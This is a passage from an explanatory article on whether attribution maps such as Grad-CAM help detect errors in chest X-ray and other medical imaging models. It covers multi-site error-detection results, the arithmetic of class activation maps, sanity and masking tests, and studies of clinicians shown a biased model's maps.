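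| Site | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Effect of adding enrichment to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, enrichment alone scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it to the detector raised the detector's score by at most 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

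Confidence was only modestly useful for identifying wrong flags, but it was more useful than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the most confident half reduced that share to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3 per cent. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

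### Why the relation reversed

In Hanoi, enrichment was somewhat informative about DenseNet-121's errors, but adding it made the detector worse. At the NIH, after accounting for the other two signs, maps concentrated on the chest had occurred slightly more often with wrong flags, so the detector had learned to treat them as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps tended to occur with correct flags. LIME and SHAP maps showed a change in the same direction, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

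Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi gave enrichment a positive weight, but the estimated gain was still only 0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024).

A different mix of findings could produce most of this reversal. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart always have an $E$ of 1.7 and maps for a lung nodule always have 1.5. High enrichment then predicts errors at a hospital where heart flags are wrong more often than nodule flags, and correct flags at a hospital where nodule flags are wrong more often. Within either finding, enrichment is constant, so it can't separate correct flags from errors at either hospital.

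The data largely fit this account. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at each finding separately, DenseNet-121's median enrichment score was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. The labels may also have contributed. Five radiologists had agreed on each label in Hanoi, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some supposed errors at the NIH were probably real findings that the labels missed.

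The study's main weakness is that enrichment is a coarse measure. A map that highlights the left lung when the disease is in the right one can score as well as a correct map, although a radiologist might notice the mistake at once. Fewer than 3 per cent of DenseNet-121's flags had an $E$ below 1, so the model clearly relied on areas outside the chest in only a few cases. The results are strong evidence against an automatic check of this kind, but they do not show how radiologists would use the maps, because no radiologists took part as readers.

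### A map that rearranges the score

For DenseNet-121, the arithmetic of the last layer helps to explain why the map adds so little. The network averages each feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ positions, a step called global average pooling. It then multiplies each average by a class weight $w_k^c$ and adds a constant $b_c$:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Both sums are finite, so their order does not matter. Adding up the channels first gives

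$$S_c - b_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. Its average is the logit $S_c$ minus a constant, so the map shows how much each position contributes to the logit. Grad-CAM gives nearly the same map. The gradient of $S_c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, so Grad-CAM is the positive part of $M^c$ divided by $Z$.

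On a grid of four positions, the maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both average 2 and give the same logit. The map therefore shows where the evidence lies, which the score does not. It cannot be used to check whether the evidence is good, because it uses the same features and weights as the decision.

Location, as measured by enrichment, did not help detect errors. This was not because enrichment duplicated confidence, since the two were almost uncorrelated among flagged findings. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and this evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. The identity does not apply to the transformer, which has no such pooling layer, but enrichment did not help there either.

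### Both models passed the randomization test

Chapagai and colleagues also ran the weight randomization test on 200 NIH images. After they replaced the weights of the final classification layer with random ones, the average rank correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer. When they also randomized the last block of layers, the values were −0.006 and 0.154. Both models' maps therefore passed the test, but users could not tell from either model's maps which flags were wrong.

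For DenseNet-121, the formula makes a pass at the first step almost automatic. Randomizing the final layer leaves the feature maps alone and replaces the weights $w_k^c$ with random weights $v_k$. The covariance of the old map with the new one $M'$, taken over the positions, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(M^c, M') = \sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(M^c, A^k)$$

If the random weights average zero, this covariance also averages zero over many random draws. Grad-CAM removes the negative values, so the result holds only approximately for its maps. Passing the test confirms that the maps depend on the learned weights, but any network with this kind of final layer would probably pass, whether it had learned to recognize disease or a hospital's scanner.

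The transformer is an even clearer example of how maps can pass a sanity check without locating disease. Its Grad-CAM maps changed with the weights, but they were often close to uniform, and their highest point never fell on an annotated collapsed lung in the NIH images.

### Masking tests on breast scans

Agreement with a radiologist's outline shows whether a map is plausible, while masking tests, such as the occlusion tests described earlier, try to measure whether it is faithful. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the result depends on the method used to hide the highest-scoring parts of the image. Their vision transformer classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant.

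The researchers masked each scan in steps of 5 per cent, starting with the highest-scoring patches, and averaged the model's confidence over all steps. A low average means the map had found patches that mattered to the prediction. They replaced patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value, or the lowest value in the scan, and also tried attention masking, which keeps the transformer from using a patch at all. The attribution methods in the table include HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations at each position, and gradient attention rollout, which combines attention weights and gradients across layers.

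| Order of masking | Extremely dark | Extremely bright | Lowest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

When patches were masked with extremely dark values, every method scored about the same as masking in random order. No real scan in the test set contained values that dark, so the first few masked patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were. The random score of 0.355 is close to one third, which is what a network with no information would give each of three classes on average. Attention masking avoids this problem, and with it Grad-CAM did far better than random order.

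In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout led under all four kinds of masking, and the differences between the two were well within the margin of error. The choice of masking mainly changed how much the good methods differed from random order. The paper concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how one masks the image, but these results support a narrower conclusion.

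The team found a second pitfall in comparing maps for a target class with maps that are the same for every class, such as plain attention maps. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random score. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from being given the class to explain. But the averaged version also used absolute gradients, which may explain part of the difference.

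The experiment used only 116 test scans and a model with 57 per cent accuracy, but it still shows that a plausible map proves little. In an example with a malignant tumour, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, but their scores under attention masking ranged from 0.336 to 0.447 over the whole test set.

### Clinicians shown a biased model's maps

In practice, a doctor decides whether a map looks suspicious. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a randomized study with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

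Each participant first assessed two patients without AI, then six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that about half of the participants also saw explanations, which were heatmaps over the X-rays, and that the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

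| Model shown | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0 per cent without AI. With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore found no reliable benefit, though it can't exclude a moderate one. It does show that the maps did not come close to offsetting the harm from the biased model.

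The result is more worrying because the team had made the warning easy to see. Jabbour said in an interview in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the biased model's explanations focused entirely on areas unrelated to the condition. The team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Most participants were not imaging specialists, and they took part through a web survey, so radiologists at work might do better.

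A smaller study of specialists found little benefit from maps even with an ordinary model. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone and 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further increase was not significant.

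In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists evaluated maps of muscle disease from a network with a built-in attention mechanism. The paper reports that the maps still fell short in anatomical precision and clinical usefulness.

### Where maps do better

Attribution maps can locate some findings very well. In the NIH images, DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps had a hit rate of 0.964 for an enlarged heart, compared with 0.053 for thickening of the membrane around the lungs in the Hanoi images. An enlarged heart is big and always in roughly the same place, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse grid. A fixed point in the middle of the heart might do almost as well, so a hospital should compare a high hit rate with that of a fixed guess, as Arun and colleagues did.

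Saporta and colleagues also found that maps overlapped the reference outlines better when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. They suggest that maps may be safer to use with confident positive predictions. However, their calculation included missed findings and false alarms, so part of the correlation may reflect that confident predictions are more often right.

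A more promising use is to monitor averages of the maps over many patients. For some findings, DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated when the model moved to a new hospital. This happened for five of the six findings that the team could compare at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and no finding's maps became more concentrated. A hospital could track such averages without labels and investigate when they change, for instance after it installs a new scanner.

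Such a monitor would have to track each finding separately, because the changes disappeared when Chapagai and colleagues pooled all findings. A change would only be a reason to look more closely. The transformer's maps became more concentrated on average at Stanford, so the direction of a change does not show whether the model has become less reliable.

Maps can also help to find missed disease when labelled local cases are available. After the researchers refitted the error detector at each site, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues nevertheless recommend using labelled local cases to reset the models' thresholds and confidence scores. With the NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 detected 42.4 per cent of cases of fluid in the lung tissue at the NIH but only 0.8 per cent at Stanford.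 Its AUROC for the condition at Stanford was 0.83, so a new threshold could recover many of the missed cases.
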